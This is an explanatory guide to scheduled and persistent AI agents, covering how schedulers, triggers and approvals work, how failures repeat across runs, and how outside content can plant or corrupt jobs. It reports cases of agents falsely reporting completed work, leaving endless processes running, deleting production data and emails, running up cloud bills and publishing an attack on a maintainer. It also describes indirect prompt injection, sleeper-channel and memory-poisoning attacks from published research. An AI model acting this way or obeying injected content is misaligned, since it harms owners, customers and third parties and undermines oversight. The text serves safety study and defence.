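# Scheduled and persistent AI agents: approving, limiting, expiring and stopping jobs that run unattended

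## What scheduled and persistent agents are, and how one run works

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop and calls tools, such as a shell, an email account, a web browser or a file store, to carry out a task. Most people first use agents in a chat window or a terminal, where they type a request, watch the work and answer questions. A scheduled agent instead starts at a set time or in response to an outside event, when the person who wanted the work may not be watching. A persistent agent keeps its instructions, notes and permissions between periods of activity, so it can resume days after anyone last wrote to it. Scheduling and persistence are usually combined, and both are now common. In *Scheduled Agents Are Unattended Agents*, a post on a security vendor's blog, Levi (2026) found that every major AI platform had a scheduler by August 2026.

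The example used throughout is an invented small company whose agent triages its support mailbox every hour. The job consists of the stored instruction ("read the new messages, answer the routine ones, leave the rest for staff"), the hourly timing, and the permission to read mail and send replies. The timing is the job's trigger, which is whatever starts an agent without a fresh human request. Each hourly execution is a run and costs $0.40, so the job's 24 daily runs cost $9.60 a day, or $288 over thirty days.

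A session is one continuous context in which an agent works. It includes the conversation so far and any files and tool results the model has in view. In a live session, somebody is there to answer a question. The mailbox agent's three a.m. run is unattended because nobody at the company sees what the agent does or could answer a prompt from it.

### One run, step by step

A language model has no clock and does nothing until a program sends it text, so a scheduler has to start each run. The scheduler is ordinary software that stores jobs and checks which are due. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people host themselves and talk to through chat apps. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, a long-running process called the Gateway holds the schedule and keeps job definitions and run history in a database, so a restart does not lose them. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent,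 the scheduler inside an open session checks for due jobs every second and lets the current turn finish before starting one, according to Anthropic's documentation.

When the mailbox job is due, the software assembles the text the model will read. The model carries nothing over from the previous run by itself, so anything it needs must be in this text or available through a tool. The text includes the stored instruction, the tool descriptions, and perhaps notes or earlier conversation. OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* describes four settings for how much context a job receives. An isolated job gets a fresh session every time. A main-session job adds its event to the agent's ongoing conversation. A current-session job runs apart from the conversation in which the user created it but reads a limited amount from the end of that conversation. A custom-session job keeps its own context from run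 to run. If the mailbox job uses a persistent session, the model can see that the same customer wrote yesterday, which it could not see in a fresh session, but it also sees any mistaken conclusions from yesterday's runs.

Anthropic's cloud jobs normally start a fresh session and make a new copy of the code repository for each run. The stored instruction is given to the agent as the run's assignment. Under Anthropic's rules, this instruction does not count as live user input, so it cannot serve as approval or consent for actions during the run.

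The model now produces either an answer or a request to call a tool. In the mailbox job, the first request might be "list the messages since 02:00". The runtime, the program around the model, checks the request against the permissions in force, carries it out and adds the result to the context. The model reads the result and produces the next request, such as opening a message or sending a reply. The loop continues until the model gives a final answer, a limit ends the run, or an action has to wait for approval. Because the runtime performs every outside action, a check there can stop a bad request before an email is sent.

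When a run ends, its result is either delivered or suppressed. OpenClaw's *Automation delivery* lists three modes for a job: announce the result in a chat, post it to a web address, or send nothing. A run with nothing to report can also end with a fixed code word, which the scheduler drops. Suppression is useful because few people would put up with a job that reports 24 times a day, but it means the owner can't tell from silence whether the job did its work. An OpenClaw run can finish successfully even though the agent says in its final reply that the task was blocked, because the scheduler does not infer failure from the model's prose. If the job's mode is to send nothing, nobody receives that reply. Similarly, "Succeeded" on one of Anthropic's cloud jobs means only that the session ended without a reported failure, so the owner has to open the transcript to learn whether the agent did the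 work. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* notes that a completed task can use up the plan's allowance even when it posts no update.

Last, the system saves what the next run will need. The scheduler records the outcome, the next due time and the number of consecutive failures. The agent may also save information. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes "scratch", a private note attached to a job. The agent can read and update it during a run, and it is included in the context of later runs.

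For the mailbox, the essential piece of state is which messages have already been answered. If the process stops after sending a reply but before saving a record of it to disk, the next run will treat the message as unanswered and reply again. OpenClaw protects its own scheduled messages against this by recording a delivery attempt before sending. If a one-time job is interrupted after that point, it stays disabled with its delivery marked unknown, and a person has to check with the recipient before trying again. This protection does not cover the side effects of arbitrary commands, scripts or other tools, so an agent that sends mail through a separate mail tool would still need its own record of what it has sent.

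### What starts a run

The simplest trigger is a clock. A job can run once at a given time, at a fixed interval, or on a pattern written in the notation of cron, the old Unix scheduler. A standard cron expression has five fields, and the mailbox job's is `0 * * * *`. Cloudflare's *Schedule tasks*, the manual for a toolkit with which developers build agents, gives the order and range of the fields:

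| Field | Allowed values | In the mailbox job | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute | 0–59 | `0` | On the hour |
| Hour | 0–23 | `*` | Every hour |
| Day of month | 1–31 | `*` | Every date |
| Month | 1–12 | `*` | Every month |
| Day of week | 0–6, Sunday is 0 | `*` | Every weekday |

An asterisk stands for every value. Changing the last field to `1-5` would limit the job to Monday through Friday, and changing the first to `*/15` would run it every fifteen minutes.

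The compact notation can mislead whoever has to approve a schedule. When an expression names both a date and a weekday, the job runs if either matches. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* gives the example of `0 9 15 * 1`, which runs at nine o'clock on every 15th and every Monday, five or six times a month, although it looks as if it runs only when the 15th is a Monday. Claude Code reads the same expression in local time for a session job and in Coordinated Universal Time for a cloud job. Vendors also spread out runs to avoid a rush on the hour, so jobs don't start exactly on time. An hourly job in a Claude Code session may start up to thirty minutes late, with the same delay each time.

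An event trigger starts a run when something happens elsewhere. ChatGPT can respond to a new Gmail message, a Slack message in a monitored channel or activity on a GitHub pull request (a proposed change to code). GitHub events can also start Anthropic's cloud jobs, as can any program that calls a web address with the job's secret token. An event-driven version of the mailbox agent would answer sooner, but the people who write to the company would control when it runs. At one run per message, a day with 300 messages would cost $120. Levi points out more generally that an attacker can use a trigger that outsiders can reach.

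A condition watcher combines a clock schedule with an event trigger. In OpenClaw, a small script checks something on a schedule, at most once every thirty seconds, and the scheduler calls the model only if the script reports a change, which saves the cost of a model call when nothing has changed. The job's reliability then depends on the script. According to OpenClaw's manual, a watcher that reports nothing when its own check fails looks healthy while it is broken.

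A heartbeat is a periodic wake-up in which an always-on agent checks its sources and pending tasks. The agent is told to see whether anything needs attention, rather than given a specific task as in the mailbox job. In April 2026, OpenClaw's documentation defined the heartbeat as a periodic turn in the agent's main session, every thirty minutes by default or every hour with some Anthropic logins. In July, the software still hid the agent's reply if it reported that nothing needed attention. Because heartbeats shared the main conversation, material the agent read during one could stay there and affect later work, which is one cause of memory pollution.

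OpenClaw has since retired the heartbeat as a separate mechanism. An upgrade tool converts each existing heartbeat into an ordinary job that the owner can edit, and setup creates a single job named "Proactive check", which normally runs every thirty minutes. Many people and other pages of OpenClaw's documentation still use the term "heartbeat".

An agent can also schedule its own next run. If a Claude Code user starts a repeating prompt with the `/loop` command and gives no interval, then after each pass the model picks a delay between one minute and one hour and prints its reason. The delay it picks also determines how fast it spends money. At $0.40 a run, running every hour costs $9.60 a day, and running every minute costs $576 a day, ignoring the time each run takes.

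Systems differ in what they do when the agent doesn't choose the time of its next run, or when a run fails. Claude Code schedules one fallback wake-up about twenty minutes later and ends the loop if the agent doesn't schedule another during that run. OpenClaw keeps the agent's chosen time within limits set on the job and returns to the normal schedule if the run failed. In Cloudflare's sample code for a polling agent, each run schedules the next whether or not it succeeded, so polling continues until something cancels it.

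### Where jobs live and what survives a closed window

Whether closing a window stops an agent depends on where the job runs. Claude Code can run jobs in the open session, on the user's computer through the desktop app, or on Anthropic's servers. The table compares these options with OpenClaw and ChatGPT, as the official documentation described them in late 2026.

| Job | Where it lives | What must stay on | Effect of closing the window | Shortest interval |
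|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, `/loop` | The session | The session | Stops the job, unless the session continues in the background | 1 minute |
| Claude Code, local scheduled task | The user's computer | The desktop app, with the computer awake | None while the app still runs | 1 hour in the form, less if the user asks Claude |
| Claude Code, cloud scheduled task | Anthropic's servers, or the organisation's own | Nothing on the user's side | None | 1 hour |
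| OpenClaw automation | The Gateway's database | The Gateway | None | 30 seconds for condition watchers |
| ChatGPT scheduled task | OpenAI's servers | Nothing on the user's side | None | 1 hour on paid plans, 1 day on the free plan |

The session row has exceptions. Pressing Ctrl+C twice in a background session only detaches the user, and a self-paced loop keeps running. If the session ends and the user later resumes it, Claude Code restores fixed-schedule jobs that are still current, but not self-paced loops. Recurring jobs of this kind delete themselves after seven days.

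Anthropic's local desktop tasks skip a run if the computer is asleep at the scheduled time. When the computer wakes, the app checks the past seven days and runs each task once to make up for its latest missed run, so a nine o'clock job can run at eleven at night. The form sets a minimum interval of one hour, but Claude can set a shorter one when a user asks for it in a session, so a company can't rely on the form to hold the mailbox job to one run an hour. OpenClaw is more cautious with overdue agent jobs. When its Gateway restarts after an outage, it reschedules them instead of running them at once.

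Levi reports that, as of August 2026, Google's Gemini has "scheduled actions" and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building business agents, supports both scheduled and event triggers. Levi says both run on the vendor's servers. Most of these products limit how many jobs an account or session may hold (ten active ones in Gemini, three to fifteen in ChatGPT depending on the plan, and fifty in a Claude Code session). A command-line agent that someone starts from the operating system's own cron has no such limit.

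Both the names and the features of these jobs have changed. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI expands ChatGPT scheduled tasks with new hub*, reported that in June ChatGPT gained a dedicated page for viewing and pausing jobs. Anthropic launched its cloud jobs as "routines" in April (*Introducing routines in Claude Code*, 2026) and now calls them scheduled tasks, though the web address, one command and some screens keep the earlier name. OpenClaw's *Automations* uses that name for what were previously called cron jobs, and the old command still works. Anyone searching an organisation's settings for these jobs should also try the old names.

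### What changes when nobody is present

A scheduled run may ask for permission when nobody is there to answer, such as at three in the morning. In the desktop version of Claude Code, the run stalls until the owner finds its session and answers. ChatGPT pauses the task. OpenClaw sends an approval card to whatever chat surfaces the owner has connected, and the run waits. Anthropic's cloud runs normally start in what it calls auto mode, in which a second model, a classifier, allows or blocks actions that would otherwise need the owner's approval. After repeated blocks, a prompt still appears and the run waits for an answer. This is a recent change, as Anthropic's documentation in April listed cloud runs as having no permission prompts.

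Levi argues that an unattended job either holds a permission in advance or fails, and that owners therefore keep adding permissions until the failures stop. The first claim is too strong for these products, since a run can also wait, but the pressure to add permissions is real and the vendors' own advice reflects it. To avoid stalls, Anthropic suggests that the owner run a new desktop task once by hand and choose "always allow" at each prompt. OpenClaw's approval card has a similar button. A click made during one supervised test becomes a standing approval for many future runs, although the owner has seen only one example of what those runs might do.

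An unattended agent can also repeat an error until someone notices. If the mailbox agent misreads the refund policy in a live session, somebody can correct it after the first bad reply. If it runs unattended from six on Friday evening to eight on Monday morning, it could give the same wrong answer to every customer who asks during those 62 hours. OpenClaw disables a recurring clock job after ten consecutive execution failures, but a run that sends a wrong answer doesn't count as an execution failure.

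The agent acts with somebody's authority. Code changes made by Anthropic's cloud jobs carry the owner's GitHub identity, and their Slack messages come from the owner's account. A new job also starts with access to every outside service the owner has connected, until the owner removes some. Levi reports that triggered agents in Copilot Studio likewise use the credentials of the person who built them. This access doesn't shrink just because the owner has stopped reading the reports or has moved to another team. Five and a half months after its approval, the mailbox agent would be on roughly its four-thousandth run, and unless someone had changed the job, it could still send mail in the company's name.

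## How unattended jobs go wrong without an attacker

The mailbox agent on its four-thousandth run can do damage without anyone attacking it. The refund policy may have changed since the owner wrote the instruction, or an earlier run may have saved a wrong note, and nobody reads the replies before they go out. Public evidence on such failures is thin, consisting mainly of one exploratory study and a handful of incidents from 2026, some described by the people involved. It shows that these failures happen, but not how often.

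### A two-week trial of always-on agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six OpenClaw agents and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with an email account, access to the chat service Discord and an unrestricted shell. The agents could edit any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues wanted to find out which failures were possible, and one example is enough to show that a failure is possible. They did not estimate how often each would occur.

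One of their case studies is about agents that don't stop. Two agents, Ash and Flux, seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, and the owner panicked and took Flux down. In fact, a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. The team then deliberately tried four times to produce a real loop. A researcher who did not own the agents made the requests, but used ordinary language and no hidden instructions.

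The researcher first asked Ash to check for recently changed files and keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one changed file, kept checking at growing intervals for about three minutes, and stopped. The researcher then asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to watch that same file for staleness, so that every check changed the file. Ash wrote two background shell scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it. Both looped with no stopping condition, and Ash announced "Setup Complete!" and moved on.

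The researcher then asked what would happen with ten files instead of one. Ash correctly listed wasted resources, contention over logs and files, and the difficulty of killing the processes later. But it left both scripts running and offered to build a more scalable version. The model could describe the problem when asked, but doing so didn't change what it did next, and in an unattended run nobody would have been there to ask.

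The other two attempts involved conversation between the agents. In one, Ash contacted Flux to compare notes. Flux mistook its own earlier Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code in public to compare with the supposed copy. Ash diagnosed the mistake correctly but did not intervene, and Flux ended the exchange after about six minutes. In the last attempt, the researcher told each agent to answer whatever the other posted and add a follow-up question. That conversation lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments in which model use is measured) before an owner stepped in. During that time, the agents designed a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for, and Flux created a cron job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

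The file check ended because its request included a stopping condition that could be met. The relay request had no stopping condition, and the monitoring request had one but made it impossible to meet. Anyone who writes a job can check in advance whether it has a stopping condition that can be met, without knowing anything about the model.

Two facts limit what can be concluded from these results. Ash and Flux both ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from early 2026, and the study's Claude Opus 4.6 agents did not take part in the loop tests. The team also found that its agents very rarely used heartbeats or cron jobs to pursue a goal on their own initiative, and usually asked for detailed instructions instead. The unwanted persistence came from how they carried out requests. By contrast, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-copying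 agent that was deliberately built to persist and ran for seven days at a time without an operator inside an isolated test network.

### A short request becomes permanent infrastructure

Ash's scripts and Flux's cron job are examples of a more general failure. Someone asks for something temporary, such as "watch this file for a while", and the agent creates a process or job with no end date. It stays on the owner's server after the conversation finishes. The person who asked probably thinks the matter is closed, and the owner may never have known about it.

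The same thing can happen with storage. When a researcher asked two other agents in the study to remember all their conversations with her, each started a file that grew with every exchange. Neither agent told their owner about the growing storage use.

A more expensive case began on 9 May 2026, when an agent asked to join DN42, a network that hobbyists run to practise internet routing. The network engineer Lan Tian described it first-hand in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the operator had given the agent full access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and a deadline for scanning the network. The agent decided it needed five large servers, each with 48 virtual processors, as well as load balancers and other services. It listed these in a template that AWS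 uses to create them, then applied the template repeatedly, creating another copy of the whole set each time.

The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Community members estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have handled the scan. The incident was only partly accidental, because DN42 participants misled the agent and wasted its traffic once they realised what it was. But the agent was responsible for the oversized servers and the repeated template, which kept costing money whether or not the scan made progress.

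### An instruction that was right when written

A scheduled job keeps using the same instruction even when the facts behind it change. Suppose the invented company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14 and updates its website, but nobody remembers that the mailbox job's instruction still says 30. The next morning, every run reads the mail and follows the instruction correctly, but gives customers the wrong refund period. An employee might have heard about the change from a colleague. The agent can use only what is in its context or what it can look up, and its instruction gives it no reason to look up a figure it already has.

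Conditions can change between writing a job and running it, even within one evening. Notebookcheck's *Free to use AI tool can burn through hundreds of Dollars*, an article from February 2026, relays a user's report about an OpenClaw heartbeat that checked every thirty minutes for pending tasks, such as a reminder for the next day. That interval is sensible while the user is awake. Overnight, the agent made about 25 checks with one of the most expensive models available, in effect just to find out whether it was daytime. Each check sent about 120,000 tokens of context and cost $0.75, for a total of $18.75. At that rate, running day and night would cost $252 a week for the checks alone.

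The nine-day conversation between Ash and Flux used about half as many tokens as one of these checks, if both sources count tokens the same way. A loop that looks alarming in a chat window can therefore cost less than heartbeat checks that report nothing. In *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, a first-hand account on Hugging Face, a user reports spending over $400 on Claude in one week running an OpenClaw agent, mostly because each session loads a large context and the system starts several sub-agents in parallel.

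Out-of-date instructions can also harm people outside the company. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun offered a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected the change, and the agent published an attack on him of about 1,100 words. One post in Shambaugh's series on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, quotes a statement by the agent's anonymous operator. The operator had told the agent to blog frequently, and to create and manage its own cron reminders for almost everything, including checking for mentions and responding to comments. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

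These instructions are reasonable for an agent that gets routine questions about its code, but they left it with a blog, a habit of publishing and no reason to check with anyone when a maintainer turned it down. The operator says they did not review the post before it appeared. Activity data published by The Shamblog shows that the agent was active for 59 hours without a long break, 51 of them after it posted the attack. The operator left the agent running for six days after the post.

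The operator's account can't be verified, and the only available logs of the agent's activity are from the code-hosting site GitHub. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that there was no agent. If the operator ordered it, this was a person using a new tool for harassment, which belongs in a different category. The agent's regular activity through day and night and the operator's admission of minimal supervision both support the explanation that it acted without direction, but they don't prove it.

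### An error copied forward through saved state

When a persistent agent saves a wrong note, the error can spread to later runs. Suppose the mailbox agent reads a thread in which staff made an exception for one customer, and it saves "refunds are allowed after 60 days". The next run sees the note without the thread, treats it as established fact, and approves another late refund. The run after that has both the note and a recent example to support the mistake. A later run could correct the error by checking the policy, but the note makes that check seem unnecessary.

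Flux's confusion about its twin was a small example of this problem. Flux received messages it had posted earlier as input and treated them as evidence from someone else.

The OpenClaw agent MJ Rathbun may be a larger example. OpenClaw agents have a file called SOUL.md, which describes the agent's personality and is loaded into every session. The default version includes an invitation for the agent to edit it. MJ Rathbun's included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", and the operator could not say when they had appeared. Shambaugh considers whether the operator wrote a combative file or the agent gradually made it combative through its own edits, and he thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between. If the agent did write some of those lines, each edit became part of the instructions it had when making the next one.

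Saved state also includes records kept by ordinary software. In an incident made public in March 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up a new website on the same infrastructure as an existing course platform. He managed the infrastructure with Terraform, a tool that records what it has created so that it can later change or remove it. According to Fortune (2026), a small setup mistake on a new laptop left the automation with wrong information about what was real and what was safe to delete. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* adds that the agent had created duplicates by mistake and was trying to remove them when it deleted the production database. AWS restored the data.

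Grigorev's agent was not a scheduled job. He was present, noticed that something was wrong and could get help. He later wrote that he had relied too much on the agent by letting it both make the changes and carry them out. But the failure required only a false record and permission to act on it. A nightly clean-up job would have both, and its owner would not find out until morning.

### A failed run that reports success

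In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher emailed a made-up secret to an agent called Ash and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After being pressed and asking for confirmation, it reset its local email setup instead and reported that the account reset was complete and the secret was gone. The reset had only cut off Ash's own access to its mail. The message was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website, where Ash's owner saw it. The next day Ash published a post about the episode that presented the reset as having worked.

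Shapira and colleagues found this pattern in several of their cases. After removing another researcher's name from its saved files, Ash told her that the record was gone, although the name was still in the current session's context. It also announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but replied again each time somebody wrote to it. Nothing in these cases suggests an intention to deceive. A language model produces a report from the text in its context, so if that text contains a command that finished without an error, the model is likely to report success. Someone has to check the outside system to find out whether the command had the intended effect.

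A false report of success matters more in a scheduled job because the agent's final message may be all the owner ever sees. The scheduler's success status doesn't correct the report, since it doesn't show whether the agent did the work. The false report can also be saved as state that later runs rely on. If a mailbox agent records "answered" for a customer's message but the reply never left the outbox, every later run will skip that customer.

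A job that never starts can look the same as one that found nothing to do. During the study, scheduled tasks often failed to run because of bugs in OpenClaw, and some agents had no working cron jobs for the first few days. People kept the agents working by noticing the failures, restarting jobs or messaging an agent to check its email. An owner who expects a healthy job to be silent would not have noticed these failures.

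### What repetition does to a small failure rate

A job that succeeds on most runs can still be likely to fail at least once over a long schedule. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, all n runs succeed with probability pⁿ. At a 99% success rate, a daily job has a probability of 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74, of running for 30 days without a failure. For an hourly job over one week (168 runs), the probability is about 0.18. The table gives the probability of a period without any failure at three success rates.

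| Success rate per run | 30 runs (a month, daily) | 168 runs (a week, hourly) | 720 runs (thirty days, hourly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.0007 |
| 99.9% | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| 99.99% | 0.997 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The mailbox job would need to succeed on about 99.94% of its runs, failing no more than about once in 1,600, to have a 90% chance of getting through a week without a failure.

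It is also hard to verify that a job is that reliable. If an owner watches n test runs and all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. It takes about 300 clean runs to show that the failure rate is below 1%, or twelve and a half days of the hourly job. Supporting the 99.94% figure would take nearly 4,800, or more than six months. Anthropic suggests one supervised test run before a desktop job goes live, which can show that the permissions are in place but provides very little evidence of reliability.

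All of this assumes that runs fail independently, so that a failure in one doesn't make a failure in the next any more or less likely. This would be roughly true if failures came only from randomness in how a model picks its words. But repeated runs of one job share the same instruction, model, tools and permissions, and often the same saved notes. If the instruction gives the wrong refund period, every run that deals with a refund is wrong. The scheduler bugs in *Agents of Chaos* stopped many runs at once, and all 25 overnight heartbeats were pointless for the same reason.

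An extreme case shows how much it matters whether failures are independent. Suppose that a company has many hourly jobs with an average failure rate of 1%. If failures are independent, each job fails an average of 1.68 times a week, with an 82% chance of at least one failure and rarely more than five. Now suppose instead that one job in a hundred has a bad instruction and fails every time, while the others never fail. Both averages stay the same, but each faulty job fails 168 times a week.

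Real jobs lie somewhere between the two, and no published data shows where, so the 0.18 is not a forecast. Shared causes make a week without failures more likely than the formula predicts, but they also make a bad week much worse. They limit what an owner can learn from past success, because a job may have worked 4,000 times under conditions that have since changed. Retrying helps when a failure is due to chance, but not when the instruction caused it, because the retry repeats the failure. These figures also exclude overlapping runs and runs the scheduler misses.

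### Choosing a script, an attended run or a scheduled agent

A scheduled agent is worth its risks only if the work needs a language model and can safely go ahead without a person. Many recurring jobs don't need a language model. Checking whether it's daytime, counting new messages or noticing that a file has changed takes a few lines of ordinary code, which costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result for the same input. Testing a script is therefore a better guide to how it will behave in later runs than testing an agent is. Scripts still need a stopping condition and an owner, as Ash's two endless loops show, and they go out of date just as an agent's instructions do.

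A script that counts the messages first, like OpenClaw's condition watchers, would save the company $3.20 a day if the mailbox is empty at eight of the 24 hourly checks. It would also give the agent eight fewer chances a day to do something unnecessary.

When the work does need judgement, the choice depends on how much damage a mistake would do. A rough estimate is the harm from one bad run multiplied by the number of runs before somebody notices. The mailbox job would run about 62 times over an unwatched weekend. Sixty-two badly worded internal summaries are tolerable, but even one wrongly approved refund or deleted folder may not be, so work that risks such mistakes is better done in an attended run.

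Watching an agent only helps if the person can act in time. In April 2026, a coding agent working on a routine task deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Two months earlier, an OpenClaw agent had deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) records that she saw what was happening and tried repeatedly to stop it remotely, but had to intervene physically. The OECD labels both summaries as AI-generated, so the details deserve some caution. Neither entry describes a scheduled job, and both suggest that watching an agent work is weak protection. An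 attended run is safer when the agent has to wait for a person's approval before taking a step that could cause harm.

Shapira and colleagues found that their unattended agents could not reliably recognise when they needed help and ask for it. On a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5, the researchers place the agents at level 2, where an agent can carry out well-defined subtasks. An agent at level 3 can also recognise when a situation is beyond its competence and hand over to a person. Yet the agents in the study had the tools to take actions that would suit level 4, such as installing software and changing their own configuration. Newer models may do better, but an owner would have to test this for the job in question.

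The outside system can also affect how much damage a mistake does. Railway, the cloud provider that hosted PocketOS's data, let customers undo deletions made on its website for 48 hours, but deletions made through its programming interface, which the agent used, took effect immediately. ITPro reports that Railway recovered the data and then extended the 48-hour window to the programming interface. The same mistake would now cause a much smaller loss, provided somebody noticed it within two days. An owner who can't make an action reversible in this way has a good reason to keep it out of a scheduled job.

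The company could divide the mailbox work among a script, the agent and staff. The script checks for new messages every hour and sends a standard acknowledgement. The agent runs only when there are new messages, which it sorts before drafting replies that staff can easily correct. It may answer routine questions, such as those about opening hours, by itself as long as somebody reads a sample of its answers each day. Refunds and account deletions wait until a member of staff is at their desk.

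## How outside content plants a job or corrupts one, and how to isolate runs

Anyone who knows the company's support address can send text to the mailbox agent. Some of that text may be an indirect prompt injection, which is text in an email, page or file that an agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. Other text may be false. A persistent agent can save what it takes from either kind and act on it days later, in a run with no visible connection to the sender.

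Outside content can plant a new job or corrupt an existing one. Somebody can check a planted job before it first runs, because the agent creates it at one identifiable moment. The mailbox job, however, takes in outside text every hour as part of its normal work, so there is no single moment to check for corruption.

### Sleeper channels

*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, May 2026), a paper on always-on agents, uses the name "sleeper channel" for an attack that enters and takes effect later, with no further action by the attacker. The attacker is someone whose messages the owner lets in but has no particular reason to trust, such as an email sender, a member of a group chat or the author of a web page. This person has no access to the owner's computer and no help from the company that supplies the model. The attack may take effect when the owner makes an innocent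 request, when the agent comes across the stored material while working by itself, or when a clock or other outside event triggers it.

Maloyan and Namiot classify these attacks on two axes, one of which is where the influence stays between entering and taking effect. The table illustrates their five labels with examples from the invented company.

| Label | Storage place | Example at the invented company |
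|---|---|---|
| M1 | The context of the current session | A false claim in one message affects the reply to the next |
| M2 | Long-term memory | The agent saves a customer's false claim as a note |
| M3 | A skill the agent wrote | The agent turns a procedure from an email into a skill |
| M4 | Files | The agent changes a settings file that another program reads |
| M5 | A schedule or other trigger | The agent creates a job that sends reports to an outsider |

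A skill is a stored procedure, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can load when a task calls for it.

The other axis is how far the effect is from the point of entry. C0 means the entry and the effect happen in the same session and channel. C1 means the effect comes through the same channel in a later session. C2 means it comes through a different channel, as when a claim from an email changes a chat message. C3 means it reaches another person, such as one of the owner's contacts. C4 means it happens outside the agent's own process, for example in the scheduler. An attack can have any one of the C2, C3 and C4 features without the others, so these three are not steps on a scale.

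Together the axes make a grid of 25 combinations. Five are impossible by definition; for example, text that exists only in one session's context can't reach a later session. Earlier research had covered ordinary injection within one session (M1 with C0) and long-term memory poisoning (M2 with C1). Maloyan and Namiot describe four more combinations and leave the other 14 out of scope. The grid helps an owner look for places where outside influence could persist, but it is not evidence that every combination works in practice.

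### A planted job that the owner asked for

In the main scenario, an outsider sends an email that recommends a daily "health check" and includes a web address the outsider controls. The agent saves a summary of the email, including the address, in its long-term memory. Days later, the owner remembers the email and asks the agent to set up the health check. The agent finds its note and creates a scheduled job that reports to the outsider's address.

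OpenClaw reserves its scheduling tool for the owner, but that rule gives no protection here because the request came from the owner. The agent has become a confused deputy, a term Maloyan and Namiot take from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. A confused deputy is a program that holds authority from one party and uses it for another party who has misled it. The outsider had no permission to create a job, but the agent used the permission it had from the owner to create one with a destination the outsider had chosen.

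The owner can see that the agent is creating the health check they wanted, but can't tell from the tool's name that the address came from a stranger's email. To notice the problem, they would need the job's provenance, a record of which sources contributed to it. Maloyan and Namiot propose a gate that checks this record before the scheduler accepts a job. In the version of OpenClaw they examined, from 27 April 2026, approval prompts covered shell commands but not changes to the schedule.

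On the grid, this attack is M5 with C4, because the influence ends up in a scheduled job and the scheduler sets it off. It got there through a note in long-term memory, so an owner who deletes the job should also look for the note. Otherwise, the next request for a health check could produce the same job again.

Maloyan and Namiot also tested whether a warning would stop the agent. They gave a model OpenClaw's security warning about outside content, the stored note inside OpenClaw's markers for such content, and the owner's request. In 19 of 20 trials, the model produced a valid request for a job that would report to the attacker's address. In the remaining trial, its output was empty. A two-stage version produced the attacker's job in 7 of 10 trials.

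These samples are small. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 99% for the 20 trials and from about 40% to 89% for the ten. Maloyan and Namiot identify the model only as a "frontier-class reasoning model", so the result doesn't show how a particular product would behave. They counted the tool calls the model wrote, and no live job ran. They report no trials without the warning, so the test shows that the warning was not enough, but not whether it helped at all. They have published a plan for a larger study with at least 200 trials per condition.

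OpenClaw's warning may have failed because it and the markers reach only the model, and no software outside the model checks them when the agent calls a tool. The stored note also doesn't need to contain a command, because the owner supplies one. A model alert to orders from strangers could still accept a stranger's address as a detail it needs to carry out the owner's order.

The scenario requires the owner to have enabled the scheduler and outbound network access, which goes beyond the paper's baseline configuration. People who use scheduled agents have already enabled the scheduler, and their jobs often need the network, so this requirement gives them little protection.

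### A legitimate job that reads false information

False information can also affect an agent's work without creating a new job. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026) tested this with posts that contained no commands. The agents read the posts during OpenClaw heartbeats, which at that time still ran in the owner's conversation, although the owner normally saw none of the background work.

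The team built an isolated copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and planted false posts in it. Some recommended a software version with a known security flaw. Others promoted the riskier of two invented financial services or discussed research papers that don't exist. Five agents took part in each of the nine scenarios. All five ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 but had different personalities, from bold to sceptical. Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged whether each agent's later answer relied on the false information, and the researchers checked a sample of those judgements by hand.

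In the first experiment, each agent read a post during a heartbeat and then immediately received a related question in the same session. Zhang and colleagues varied whether a moderator seemed to have written the post and whether all the comments agreed with it. When the post had both signs of credibility, the bold agent gave misleading answers in 61% of trials and the sceptical agent in 17%. The average across the five agents was about 47%.

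Agreement among the comments influenced the agents more than the author's apparent status did. This helps attackers, who may be unable to become moderators but can easily open several accounts that support one another. Giving the agents web search did not reliably help, because they could decide not to search, or could search and still believe the post. With search, the bold agent still gave misleading answers in 61% of trials.

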